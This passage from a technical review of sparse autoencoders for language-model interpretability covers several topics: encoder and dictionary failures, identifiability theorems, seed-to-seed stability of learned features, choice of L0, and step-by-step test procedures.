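In their conference abstract, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the failures to amortisation and report substantial gains from running inference on an SAE's dictionary. In the full text, they instead treat the dictionary as the main cause, though in one experiment swapping the encoder also closed part of the gap. Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, blame the encoder, and report that several common defects, such as latents that never turn on, became milder when they relied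 less on one-pass inference.

The faults are also hard to separate because the encoder's codes determine how the dictionary changes during training. Vafaii and colleagues therefore replaced both parts. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder. It finds a presence probability for each latent through repeated updates in which overlapping atoms suppress each other, and it corrects for the slow learning of rare features. Removing the interactions between latents made the learned atoms worse, and the effect grew as overlap increased. On Gemma-2-2B with 524,288 latents, BeFOND's best single latent classified text with 78.9% accuracy on average, compared with 77.4% for the best one-pass SAE trained on the same amount of data. Another iterative method, which learned its dictionary in the ordinary way, reached only 75.1%, so iteration alone was not enough to beat the one-pass SAE. BeFOND's latents are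 binary, so it estimates whether a feature is present but not how strong it is on a given input.

### Turning the swap into a procedure

On synthetic data, one can fill in all four entries of the table above:

1. Run FISTA with the true dictionary. If this fails, the activations may not contain enough information, or L1 may be the wrong search for atoms that overlap this much. Neither part of the SAE is yet to blame.
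2. Run FISTA on the SAE's dictionary, choosing λ afresh. A score near that of step 1 means that the dictionary is good and the encoder is at fault.
3. Fix the true dictionary and train a one-pass encoder for it. A score well below that of step 1 means that the encoder would fail even with perfect atoms.
4. Compare the learned atoms with the true ones by their cosines, and check separately what share of the active latents is correct and what share of the present features they cover.
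5. Repeat the first three steps on combinations of features that were absent from training.

If steps 2 and 3 both give low scores, the encoder and the dictionary are both at fault. Step 4 matters because a single correlation may not identify the cause. Good atoms with the wrong latents active can score the same as bad atoms whose errors partly cancel.

On a language model, only the second step is possible, and there is no score from the true dictionary to compare it with. One can still check whether FISTA, at the same L0, changes which latents are active and whether the new codes do better on labelled text. The labelled text is needed because better reconstruction does not guarantee better classification. Vafaii and colleagues cite tests in which extra ISTA steps improved a BatchTopK SAE's reconstructions but hardly changed how well its latents predicted labels. They also cite *Training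 Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025), in which SAEs that select one atom at a time reconstructed Gemma-2-2B's activations better than one-pass SAEs but did worse at classification.

The replacement must also search for atoms rather than rank them all in a single pass. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the encoder's supports overlapped by about 82% with those of a simplified matching pursuit on the same dictionary. But that matching pursuit ranked all atoms in a single pass, much as the encoder did, so both could have made the same mistakes about interference between atoms.

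## Checking whether the data determine the dictionary

A learned dictionary can be wrong because training ended at a poor solution, which a better algorithm could improve. It can also be wrong because several dictionaries fit the activations equally well, in which case no algorithm can find the true one from the data alone.

### How sparse data reveal the atoms

Suppose there is no noise. If only one feature is present at a time, every activation lies on a line through one of the atoms, so these lines give the dictionary. If two features are present at a time, activations with support {1, 2} lie in the plane of d₁ and d₂, and activations with support {1, 3} lie in the plane of d₁ and d₃. The planes meet in a single line, which is the direction of atom 1. The same argument applies when k features are present, with k-dimensional subspaces in place of planes.

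It relies on four conditions:

- There are enough distinct supports. Atom 1 appears as an intersection only if two supports share feature 1 and nothing else.
- Magnitudes vary. If features 1 and 2 always have equal magnitudes, their activations lie on the line through d₁ + d₂ and don't reveal the plane.
- There are enough samples. Any two activations lie in some plane, so a plane is evidence of a shared support only if at least three activations lie in it.
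- The dictionary keeps sparse codes apart. In three dimensions, the planes of supports {1, 2} and {3, 4} also meet in a line, although no atom points along it. In four or more dimensions they meet only at zero, unless the four atoms are linearly dependent. The general requirement is again a spark above 2k.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved a theorem of this kind in 2006. They assumed at least k + 1 activations for every possible support, with no accidental alignments, and placed similar conditions on any competing dictionary and its codes. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) removed the conditions on the competitor. Under its theorem, any dictionary of the same size that rebuilds all the data with at most k atoms per activation must be the true dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its atoms.

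With randomly drawn magnitudes, k + 1 activations per support are enough. For 16 atoms with 3 present there are 560 supports, so 2,240 activations suffice. For 16,384 atoms with 64 present there are about 10¹⁸⁰ supports, more than any training set could cover. The theorem gives a sufficient number, but the necessary number may be far smaller. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) proved that on the order of n log n activations determine the codes when the dictionary is square and the codes are random and sparse. For n = 2,304 that is about 18,000 times a constant. But a square dictionary has no more atoms than dimensions, so the result doesn't cover superposition.

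These theorems also assume that the analyst knows the number of atoms. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) relax this assumption in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. If the data contain every combination of K features with varied magnitudes, any smaller dictionary that still fits exactly must use at least 2K atoms on some input. They also consider dictionaries that are too small to fit exactly, as most SAEs probably are. A near-optimal dictionary with m atoms recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. If frequencies fall as 1/rank², the number of features guaranteed to be recovered is proportional to only √m, which is 128 for 16,384 atoms. In their simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share of the features than this guarantees.

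### Data that determine more than an SAE finds

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on 50,000 synthetic activations built from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 features present at a time. This is over twenty times the 2,240 activations above, and a random dictionary of this size meets the spark condition. The atoms of a TopK SAE had an average cosine of 0.97 with the true atoms, compared with 0.63 for an L1-trained SAE. Both SAEs had the same data, so the L1 result is due to the training method, not a lack of information.

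Song and colleagues use the uniqueness theorem to explain TopK's success. Their explanation assumes that the encoder recovers every k-sparse code exactly from the activation that code produces. A one-pass TopK encoder can't do this when atoms outnumber dimensions and k is at least 2. O'Neill and colleagues' proof for ReLU encoders also applies here, because TopK doesn't change the scores of the latents it keeps. An SAE can therefore only approach the theorem's conditions, so a version of the theorem that tolerates some reconstruction error is needed.

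### Two features that always occur together

Suppose that features 1 and 2, with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), are either both present or both absent, and that their magnitudes vary independently between 1 and 2. Every support that contains one also contains the other, so no intersection isolates either atom. The data determine the plane but not the two directions in it:

| Pair of atoms | Code for (1, 1) | Code for (1.5, 1) | Sum for (1.5, 1) |
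|---|---|---|---|
| True: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1) | 2.50 |
| Narrow: (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894) | (0.75, 0.75) | (1.49, 0.37) | 1.86 |
| Wide: (0.96, −0.28) and (−0.28, 0.96) | (1.47, 1.47) | (2.04, 1.64) | 3.68 |

All three pairs reconstruct every activation exactly with at most two positive coefficients, and so do infinitely many others. They differ in their directions and magnitudes, but not in when the pair of features is present.

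A limit on the number of active latents does not favour the true pair. An L1 penalty breaks the tie, but it favours the narrow pair, which has the smallest penalty of any pair that covers the data. Every training run could then find the same wrong atoms. If the magnitudes also took values close to zero, the data would fill the whole quadrant between the true atoms. The true pair would then be the narrowest that covers the data, so the L1 penalty would select it.

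More data of the same kind wouldn't help, but activations that contain feature 1 without feature 2 would. If feature 2 sometimes occurs without feature 1, but feature 1 never occurs without feature 2, the data can determine when each is present but not feature 1's direction, as Peng and colleagues show for features in a hierarchy.

### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

A dictionary that contains both the true pair and the narrow pair can represent the activation (1, 1) with the code (1, 1, 0, 0) or the code (0, 0, 0.75, 0.75). Two training runs could therefore learn this same dictionary and still share no active latents on that input. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a similar construction to prove that a stable dictionary need not give stable codes. For such a dictionary, any encoder can be replaced by an equally accurate one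 that activates different latents. The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but it doesn't show that SAEs usually learn them.

Nelson and colleagues then prove that two SAEs must nearly agree under four conditions. Both must have a low reconstruction error, and their codes must have varied magnitudes. The supports must be rich enough that any atom is sometimes the only one that two activations share, and that any two atoms sometimes occur in separate activations that share no atoms. Features that always occur together fail this condition. Each dictionary must also satisfy an approximate version of the restricted isometry property. For two independent activations, the inequality that defines the property, with its constant δ, has to hold only for codes whose atoms are all active in at least one of the two. The two dictionaries and their codes then match up to order and sign, with an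 error that shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

This version leaves out sets of atoms that never arise from two activations, but it still applies to pairs of similar atoms. Because the two activations are independent, any two atoms that are ever active will sometimes both be in S, even if no single activation contains both. A pair with a cosine of 0.9 therefore forces δ to be at least 0.9.

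Nelson and colleagues measure the property with an average that is easier to compute. They sum each atom's squared cosines with the other atoms in S, then average these sums over the atoms. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the average is about 79/768, or 0.10. TopK SAEs on the language model Pythia-160M scored 0.183. The average can be low even when two atoms are identical, since one such pair among 80 atoms adds only 0.025.

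They make three changes to a TopK SAE. First, they switch to Zhu and colleagues' signed TopK rule, which allows negative latents, and keep 40 latents active. Second, they penalize the average just described, which pushes apart atoms that compete for the same input. Third, they use a five-step encoder that feeds its current code back into the scores, much like learned ISTA. The table shows the results as these changes are added one at a time. Atom match is the average absolute cosine between paired atoms from two runs, and support overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

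| Encoder | Synthetic: atom match | Synthetic: support overlap | Pythia: atom match | Pythia: support overlap | Pythia: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| Signed TopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| With isometry penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

The synthetic data had 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions and no noise. Two runs of the signed TopK SAE learned dictionaries that matched well, but they shared only about 26 of their 40 active latents (an overlap of 0.487). When Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit, the overlap rose to 0.914, so most of the disagreement came from the encoders. The five-step encoder removed nearly all of the disagreement. The comparison with ordinary TopK is less fair because the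 true coefficients could be negative. Ordinary TopK allows only positive codes, so it would have needed two latents for each feature, but it had only one.

The gains on Pythia are mixed. Allowing negative latents helped most. The isometry penalty lowered the average to 0.114, close to the level of random directions, and raised the overlap under matching pursuit from 0.398 to 0.472. However, it made the SAE's own encoder less consistent. The five-step encoder had the lowest error and the lowest support overlap. Its codes still differed less between runs than ordinary TopK's in distance relative to code size (0.297 against 0.492), so the latents that differed were probably weak. Nelson and colleagues suspect optimisation is the main remaining obstacle. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, the isometry penalty did improve the encoder's overlap, from 0.524 to 0.585.

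### How often training runs agree

Most studies of agreement compare only the atoms. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They paired the latents one to one so as to maximise the average cosine, once using the encoder weights and once using the atoms. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Later studies mostly kept the 0.7 threshold but compared only the atoms:

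| Study | Source of activations | Latents | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 512 | 91.8% |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Sentences from a 7B reasoning model | 15 | 93.3% |

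The last row comes from Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, who used a tiny dictionary to sort reasoning steps into types. Agreement falls as dictionaries grow, but the models and criteria also differ between rows. Even among Peng and colleagues' SAEs, the largest kept 64 latents per input while the other two kept 32, and Paulo and Belrose found that keeping more latents lowers agreement. Peng and colleagues also tried only one alternative seed at each width.

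The threshold of 0.7 is far above chance, since the best match for a random direction among 16,384 others in 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.15. The threshold is still lenient, because two atoms with a cosine of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart.

Some latents without a match are still interpretable. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its activity well from that description. Its partner in the other run had a cosine of about 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of words. Training more SAEs finds more such latents, but each additional run adds fewer. Across nine runs, about 35% of a run's latents still appeared in no other run.

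Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that the right architecture and training can achieve high consistency, and that researchers should report it as routinely as reconstruction error. They point out that if features change between runs, researchers must interpret them again after each run, and any circuit built from them is in doubt. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, reached an average cosine of 0.80 between paired atoms. Common latents matched much better than rare ones, with averages ranging from 0.964 for the most active group to 0.514 for the least active. Descriptions of closely matched latents were rated 8.28 out of 10 on average for similarity of meaning, compared with 1.71 for the worst matches.

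Many latents can lack a good match even when the average cosine is 0.80. In Song and colleagues' data, about 17% of pairs had a cosine below 0.58. Paulo and Belrose counted matches instead of averaging, required the encoder weights to match too, and used twice as many latents at a different site in the model. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to, and the average alone is of little use for predicting whether a particular latent will reappear.

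Results conflict on whether L1-trained SAEs are more consistent than TopK SAEs. Song and colleagues found them less consistent, partly because many of their latents were rarely active. Paulo and Belrose found them more consistent, as did Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In their GPT-2 comparison, with 62 to 64 latents active, 81% of the L1 latents reappeared in at least 95% of other runs, compared with 52% for TopK, but the L1 SAE explained less of the variance (0.833 against 0.892). The example of the two inseparable features suggests one possible reason for the higher stability, since the L1 penalty can differ between dictionaries that are equally good under a TopK rule.

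Agreement can also rise because the dictionary shrinks. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small L2 penalty on the weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of live latents found in all three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the SAE they examined most closely, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive, so the number of shared latents rose much less than the share did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not test this.

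### Unstable atoms in a stable subspace

When an atom fails to reappear, its direction may be missing from the new dictionary, or the new dictionary may describe the same region with different atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 activations to find out which. About 10% of the latents were unstable, reappearing in at most 5% of other runs. Extending training to 10 billion tokens reduced this share only to about 8%.

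A synthetic test shows how such latents can arise. Gerasimov and colleagues placed 80 features in general directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane. Any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3 and the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply. The SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the runs found similar low-dimensional subspaces for them. So SAEs can recover some features reliably even when another part of the dictionary is ambiguous.

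The unstable atoms in GPT-2 followed a similar but weaker pattern. They occupied a subspace with fewer effective dimensions than that of the stable atoms, and the main directions of this subspace in one run accounted well for the unstable atoms in another. But its effective dimension was still roughly 450 to 500, out of 768, so knowing that an atom lies in it narrows down the atom's direction much less than knowing that it lies in a particular plane. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises in this way.

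Unstable latents also mattered less to the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them did much less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for their lower activity. The descriptions of unstable latents more often concerned word fragments, capitals and punctuation.

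### Agreement is not truth

Runs can disagree even when each has found the true features. Song and colleagues trained an SAE with 160 latents on data built from 80 synthetic features. The best-matching latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Each run used the 80 extra latents differently.

Wang and colleagues found the opposite in a test with 100 features in 80 dimensions. Ordinary TopK SAEs had an average cosine of 0.572 with one another but only 0.479 with the true features. If each run had made independent errors, the cosine between two runs would have been roughly the square of their cosine with the true features, or 0.23, so the runs evidently shared errors. SAEs trained to rank their latents in a fixed order had an average cosine of 0.814 with the true features. The square of that is 0.663, almost exactly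 the observed cosine between runs, 0.664. This is only a rough check, because averages can hide large differences between atoms, but it suggests that averaging matched atoms across runs would help the ordered SAEs more.

Stability can also occur when the data contain no separate features that switch on and off. Suppose activations have length 1 and are spread evenly along an arc from 0 to 90 degrees, perhaps because the model represents one continuous quantity, such as the time of day. An SAE with two latents, one active at a time, does best with atoms at 22.5 and 67.5 degrees. Every run that reaches this optimum finds the same two atoms, and they account for about 95% of the squared length of the activations.

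If the arc is a full circle, eight evenly spaced atoms fit just as well, but rotating all eight together doesn't change the error, so separate runs will usually disagree. Agreement between runs depends here on whether the curve has ends, and neither the arc nor the circle fits the sparse linear model. Paulo and Belrose suggest that such curved features could explain some of the disagreement in real SAEs.

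The arc also shows a weakness in comparisons across dictionary sizes. Peng and colleagues found that 72.6% of the atoms in their 4,096-latent SAE for Gemini embeddings had matches in every larger SAE, which they take as support for the existence of basic features. But on the arc, an SAE with four latents puts its atoms at 11.25, 33.75, 56.25 and 78.75 degrees. Each of the two original atoms is then 11.25 degrees from a new one, with a cosine of 0.98, so both would count as matched. All the atoms moved when the dictionary grew, which is a better sign that they are not real. Peng and colleagues' other evidence includes SAEs trained on different texts, which shared 26–59% of their atoms. They also argue that sparse features with correlated activity can produce curved shapes.

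As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable share collapsed, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. The stability in the trained model therefore reflects something the model learned, which could be a set of sparse features or a curve like the arc.

### A test procedure

On a language model, the following steps can show which parts of a dictionary the data determine and where the sparse model itself is in doubt:

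1. Train at least five SAEs that differ only in their seeds. For each latent, record its best cosine in every other run, how often it is active and how large it is when active. Report the whole distribution of cosines and the number of live latents, not just the share above 0.7.
2. Run the SAEs on the same held-out activations and compare the codes of matched latents. Measure the overlap of the supports separately from the difference in magnitudes. If the atoms agree but the supports do not, repeat the comparison with matching pursuit in place of the encoders. Better agreement then points to the encoders, while continued disagreement suggests that the dictionary allows several codes.
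3. Look for latents that are almost never active without each other. Treat each such group as a subspace with a known presence and undetermined directions, unless new text can separate its members.
4. For the unstable latents, test whether their atoms span the same subspace in each run. Compare the result with random subspaces of the same dimension, since large subspaces overlap by chance.
5. Double the number of latents and check whether the old atoms stay in place or all shift. A general shift suggests that the SAE is dividing up a curve or a cloud of points.
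6. Repeat the first step on a randomly initialised copy of the model and on random normal vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Neither control contains learned sparse features, so stability that also appears there is no evidence for them.
7. Add a few artificial features to the real activations, with known directions, rates and magnitudes, and train again. Include one pair that always occurs together. The SAEs should recover the separate features and fail on the pair. If they miss the separate features too, agreement between runs is a poor guide to truth at those rates and magnitudes.

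## Setting how many features may be active

In a spike-and-slab model, the presence rate w determines how large an observation must be before presence is more likely than absence. With noise of standard deviation 1 and a slab of standard deviation 3, this cutoff is 3.57 if w is 0.01 and 2.73 if w is 0.1. Suppose we observe 10,000 coefficients once each and report every one whose observation exceeds the cutoff in absolute value. On average, we get:

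| Coefficients present | Cutoff | Correct reports | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.57 | 26 | 4 |
| 100 | 2.73 | 39 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 3.57 | 259 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2.73 | 388 | 57 |

When 100 are present, the lower cutoff finds 13 more of them but adds 59 false reports. When 1,000 are present, it finds 129 more and adds 54 false reports. Anyone who trains an SAE makes a similar choice when setting k or the penalty weight λ.

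### Estimating the presence rate

Johnstone and Silverman (2004), in *Needles and Straw in Haystacks*, estimate w from the data by marginal maximum likelihood. If a share w of the coefficients is present, an observation y has the density

f(y) = (1 − w)φ(y) + w g(y)

where φ and g are again the densities of y when the feature is absent and present. The method picks the w that maximises Σ log f(y) over all observations. At the maximum, w equals the average inclusion probability, which is also the EM update for the presence rate in dictionary learning.

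This works even though most present coefficients are too weak to identify individually. With the slab above, about 21 of the 10,000 observations would lie beyond ±4 if w were 0.01, and about 206 if w were 0.1. The number of large observations therefore gives a good estimate of w.

Johnstone and Silverman then estimate each coefficient by its posterior median, which is exactly zero when the observation is below a threshold in magnitude. A smaller w gives a higher threshold, up to a cap of √(2 log n), or 4.29 for 10,000 coefficients. They tested the method on 10,000 values, of which between 5 and 10,000 were nonzero and spread evenly between −5 and 5. Without a threshold, the average squared error is 1. With 5 nonzero values, the best threshold cuts it to 0.01 or less. With all 10,000 nonzero, a threshold of 4.29 would raise it to about 5.5. The estimated threshold stayed close to the best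 one however many values were nonzero.

The method assumes a shape for the slab, so it has the same weakness as every other estimate of missed features that assumes a distribution of magnitudes. It also assumes independent noise, but SAE scores contain interference from overlapping atoms.

### What a fixed count assumes

A TopK encoder has no presence rates. It activates k features on every input, which suits data in which every input contains the same number of features. If 1,000 features are each present independently with probability 0.05, the number present has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 6.9, and it equals 50 on about 6% of inputs. With k = 50, even an encoder that always ranks present features above absent ones would get the support wrong on the other 94%. Across all inputs, it would miss an average of about 2.7 present features and include about 2.7 absent ones.

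Correlated features make this worse. If every pair of features had a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the number of active features would rise from 6.9 to about 23. Many TopK encoders also apply a ReLU, so they can return fewer than k positive latents, but never more.

BatchTopK fixes only the total number of active features in a batch. Bussmann and colleagues used batches of 4,096 activations, and in the independent example the average count over such a batch has a standard deviation of only 0.11, so fixing the total does almost no harm if k is right. But BatchTopK compares all latents on the same scale, so a feature whose magnitudes are always small is dropped in favor of features with larger ones.

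JumpReLU has a threshold for each latent, but it isn't equivalent to a model with separate presence rates, because with orthogonal atoms the best threshold is still √λ for every latent, however rare its feature is. The spike-and-slab cutoffs of 3.57 for the rarer feature and 2.73 for the more common one correspond to λ = 12.8 and λ = 7.4.

Two newer designs predict a count for each input. *AdaptiveK* (2025) sets it from a linear estimate of how complex the text is. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict it, with a penalty when the average exceeds a budget that the user still has to choose. They argue that BatchTopK's varying counts are largely incidental, since several high scores may reflect redundancy instead of several concepts. Their network gave higher counts to images with text or several objects than to an image of a single bird against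 a plain sky. On Gemma-2-2B with a budget of 40, SoftSAE explained 84.6% of the variance, slightly less than the 85.7% of TopK and BatchTopK.

### The wrong L0 can give the wrong dictionary

In *Sparse but Wrong*, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso tested whether lowering L0 just leaves out the weakest features, as many researchers have assumed. They used synthetic data in which each coefficient is a switch times a magnitude. The data had 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions and no noise. Presence rates fell steadily from 0.345 for the first feature to 0.05 for the last, and correlations between the switches were random. On average, 11 features were present. Magnitudes had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15, according to a blog post about the experiment, *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*.

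Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents, the same as the number of features:

- At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature exactly.
- At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for common features were worst.
- At an L0 of 18, many latents were right, but others were mixtures.

They then built an SAE from the true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong dictionary. An error of 4.88 is about what one would expect, since the limit leaves out six features per input, each with a squared magnitude of about 0.8. The wrong dictionary does better because each latent can represent parts of several features.

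Starting training with too low an L0 also causes errors that persist after L0 is raised. Many latents stayed wrong when L0 began at 2 and rose to 11, whereas the SAE still learned the true features when L0 began at 20 and fell to 11.

### Why a low limit favours mixtures

For example, suppose there are two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with magnitude 1 when present. Feature 1 occurs alone on 15% of inputs, feature 2 alone on 15%, and both together on 10%. The SAE can use only one latent per input.

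With the true atoms, the squared error is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.10. If the first atom is turned to (0.894, 0.447), the error is 0.2 whenever feature 1 is present, with or without feature 2, and 0 when feature 2 is alone. The average is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, so the wrong dictionary has half the average error of the true one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for orthogonal features and a TopK encoder that uses the atoms as its weights and has no offsets. As atom i starts to turn towards feature j, the error changes at the rate

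−2 × P(latent i is on and feature j is present but left out) × (average of mᵢmⱼ in those cases)

This is negative whenever such inputs exist, so the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum, and training that starts there will move away from it.

The theorem's condition applies to individual inputs, not to the average number of features present. In the two-feature example, that average is only 0.5, yet a limit of 1 is too low on 10% of inputs. In the earlier example with 1,000 features, a TopK limit of 50 matches the average but is too low on about 46% of inputs. A fixed count can therefore distort the dictionary even when k equals the true average, although the pressure towards distortion is weak if few features are left out.

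The theorem predicts that latents will include a positive amount of any feature that is sometimes left out, even an uncorrelated one, which doesn't quite match the experiments. In a smaller test with five features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found positive mixing for positively correlated features, negative mixing for negatively correlated ones, and none when the correlation was zero. This is probably because the decoder's offset can supply the average of whatever the latents leave out, so mixing a feature into a latent reduces the error only if the latent's activity predicts whether the missing part is above or below that average. Negative mixing would be particularly awkward in a language model, where a latent for French poetry could contain a negative amount of Harry Potter just because the two rarely occur together.

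Maximum likelihood avoids this bias in principle. If a spike-and-slab model is correct, the true dictionary and presence rates give the highest expected log-likelihood, because the model puts no hard limit on the number of active features. But the usual prior treats the switches as independent, so when features are correlated, the model is wrong and the guarantee does not apply.

When L0 is too high, the true features are not identifiable. If only one of two features is present in any input but the SAE may use two latents, many pairs of atoms reconstruct every input exactly, as with two features that always occur together. *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, an earlier blog post, used data with a true L0 of 5 and recovered the true features by minimizing the sum of the error at a limit of 4 and 20 times the error at a limit of 8. The two limits seem to have corrected each other's faults,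 though someone still had to choose limits on either side of the true value. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) averages the error over every limit from 1 to 128.

### What a plot of error against L0 can show

Papers on SAEs usually compare designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve. Below the true L0, this comparison can favour the wrong design. In the experiment with 50 features, the SAE built from the true features would have a higher reconstruction error than the trained one at an L0 of 5, so a researcher relying on the plot would reject a perfect dictionary.

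This weakens some of the evidence for newer encoders. Bussmann and colleagues compared designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 16, 32 and 64 active latents. If the right number is nearer 200, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate for that layer, lower error at those settings could come from better features or from more effective mixing. The plots still show how much of an activation a code of a given size preserves, which is what matters for compression.

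Even with the right L0, better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 features present at once. The features overlap, and many are correlated or form hierarchies. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents. Matching pursuit explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly. As overlap increased, its reconstructions improved while its feature recovery got worse.

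The test was not solved at any L0 between 15 and 45. Each latent was scored as a detector of its closest feature using F1, which combines precision (the share of the latent's activations that are correct) with recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent finds). The best design reached an F1 of about 0.88, while classifiers trained with the true labels averaged 0.974. Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, much as lowering the cutoff does in the first table.

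### Looking for the right L0 in a language model

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing in the dictionary by averaging the absolute cosine over all pairs of atoms. If two otherwise orthogonal atoms each contain 0.2 of the same third feature, their cosine is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. That is small for one pair, but a dictionary of 32,768 atoms has over 500 million pairs, so widespread mixing should raise the average. On the synthetic data, the average was lowest at the true L0.

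They then trained BatchTopK SAEs of that size on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the average cosine rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used a few latents to label text, tested on more than 100 tasks, also did best at an L0 near 200. The agreement is encouraging because the cosine measure doesn't use labels. Most public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100.

The upper end is much less clear. At layer 5 of Gemma, the measure changed little over a wide range above 200, and its minimum fell within that range. At layer 12, the minimum was near 200 for BatchTopK but between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure for ruling out clearly wrong values, especially low ones, not for finding an exact optimum.

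Measuring the number of active features directly doesn't settle how many to allow either. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tested several ways to estimate this number. On synthetic data, counting the nonzero entries of L1 codes gave too high a number. Two better measures, which compare the total size of the code with its largest coefficient, tracked the true number only up to about 20 and then levelled off, so they couldn't distinguish 100 active features from 200.

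### Evidence against simply raising L0

Other tests favour lower values of k. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. For rare latents in TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share fell from 64.5% with k = 32 to 49.7% with k = 128, while reconstruction improved. At k = 128, many active latents were just above the cutoff, so a small change in wording could push them below it. Raising k also makes latents active more often, so the "rare" group may have contained different latents at each setting, which could explain part of the drop.

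*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) compared TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with three random seeds. With k = 64, 64% of latents reappeared in both other runs. The share fell to 56% with k = 128 and 3% with k = 256, where only about a fifth of latents were active often enough to study.

These results conflict less with an L0 of 200 for Gemma than they seem to, because the models differ in size. The formula for L1 recovery without noise, 2k log(n/k), gives a limit of about 50 active features for the Pythia SAEs, 75 for the largest GPT-2 SAEs and 230 for the Gemma SAEs. The settings that did badly were well above the limit for their SAEs, while 200 is just below the limit for Gemma. The formula assumes a random dictionary, so the match may be partly luck.

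But an L0 of 200 could be right for learning the atoms and still give unreliable codes. The stricter formulas from compressed sensing imply that, with Gemma's 2,304 dimensions and 32,768 atoms, the lasso in noise can find the exact support for only about 106 features, and a single layer of thresholds for about 43. If 200 features really are present, a one-pass encoder will probably misidentify some of them on almost every token.

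Balagansky and colleagues found a more direct conflict on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. TopK and BatchTopK latents were less interpretable with k = 128 than with k = 32, by an automated score. If both settings are below the right L0, raising k should have improved interpretability. The score may measure something other than how little the latents mix features, or the SAEs' larger dictionaries of 65,536 atoms may have affected the result.

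### Whether one right value exists

The true L0 is unusually clear in the synthetic experiments because almost every present feature has a magnitude near 1. In a language model, many features could be present with small magnitudes, and the number counted as present would then depend on which magnitudes one considers worth reporting. For example, if magnitudes followed an exponential distribution with mean 1, 90% of the present features would exceed a cutoff of 0.1, but only 37% would exceed a cutoff of 1.

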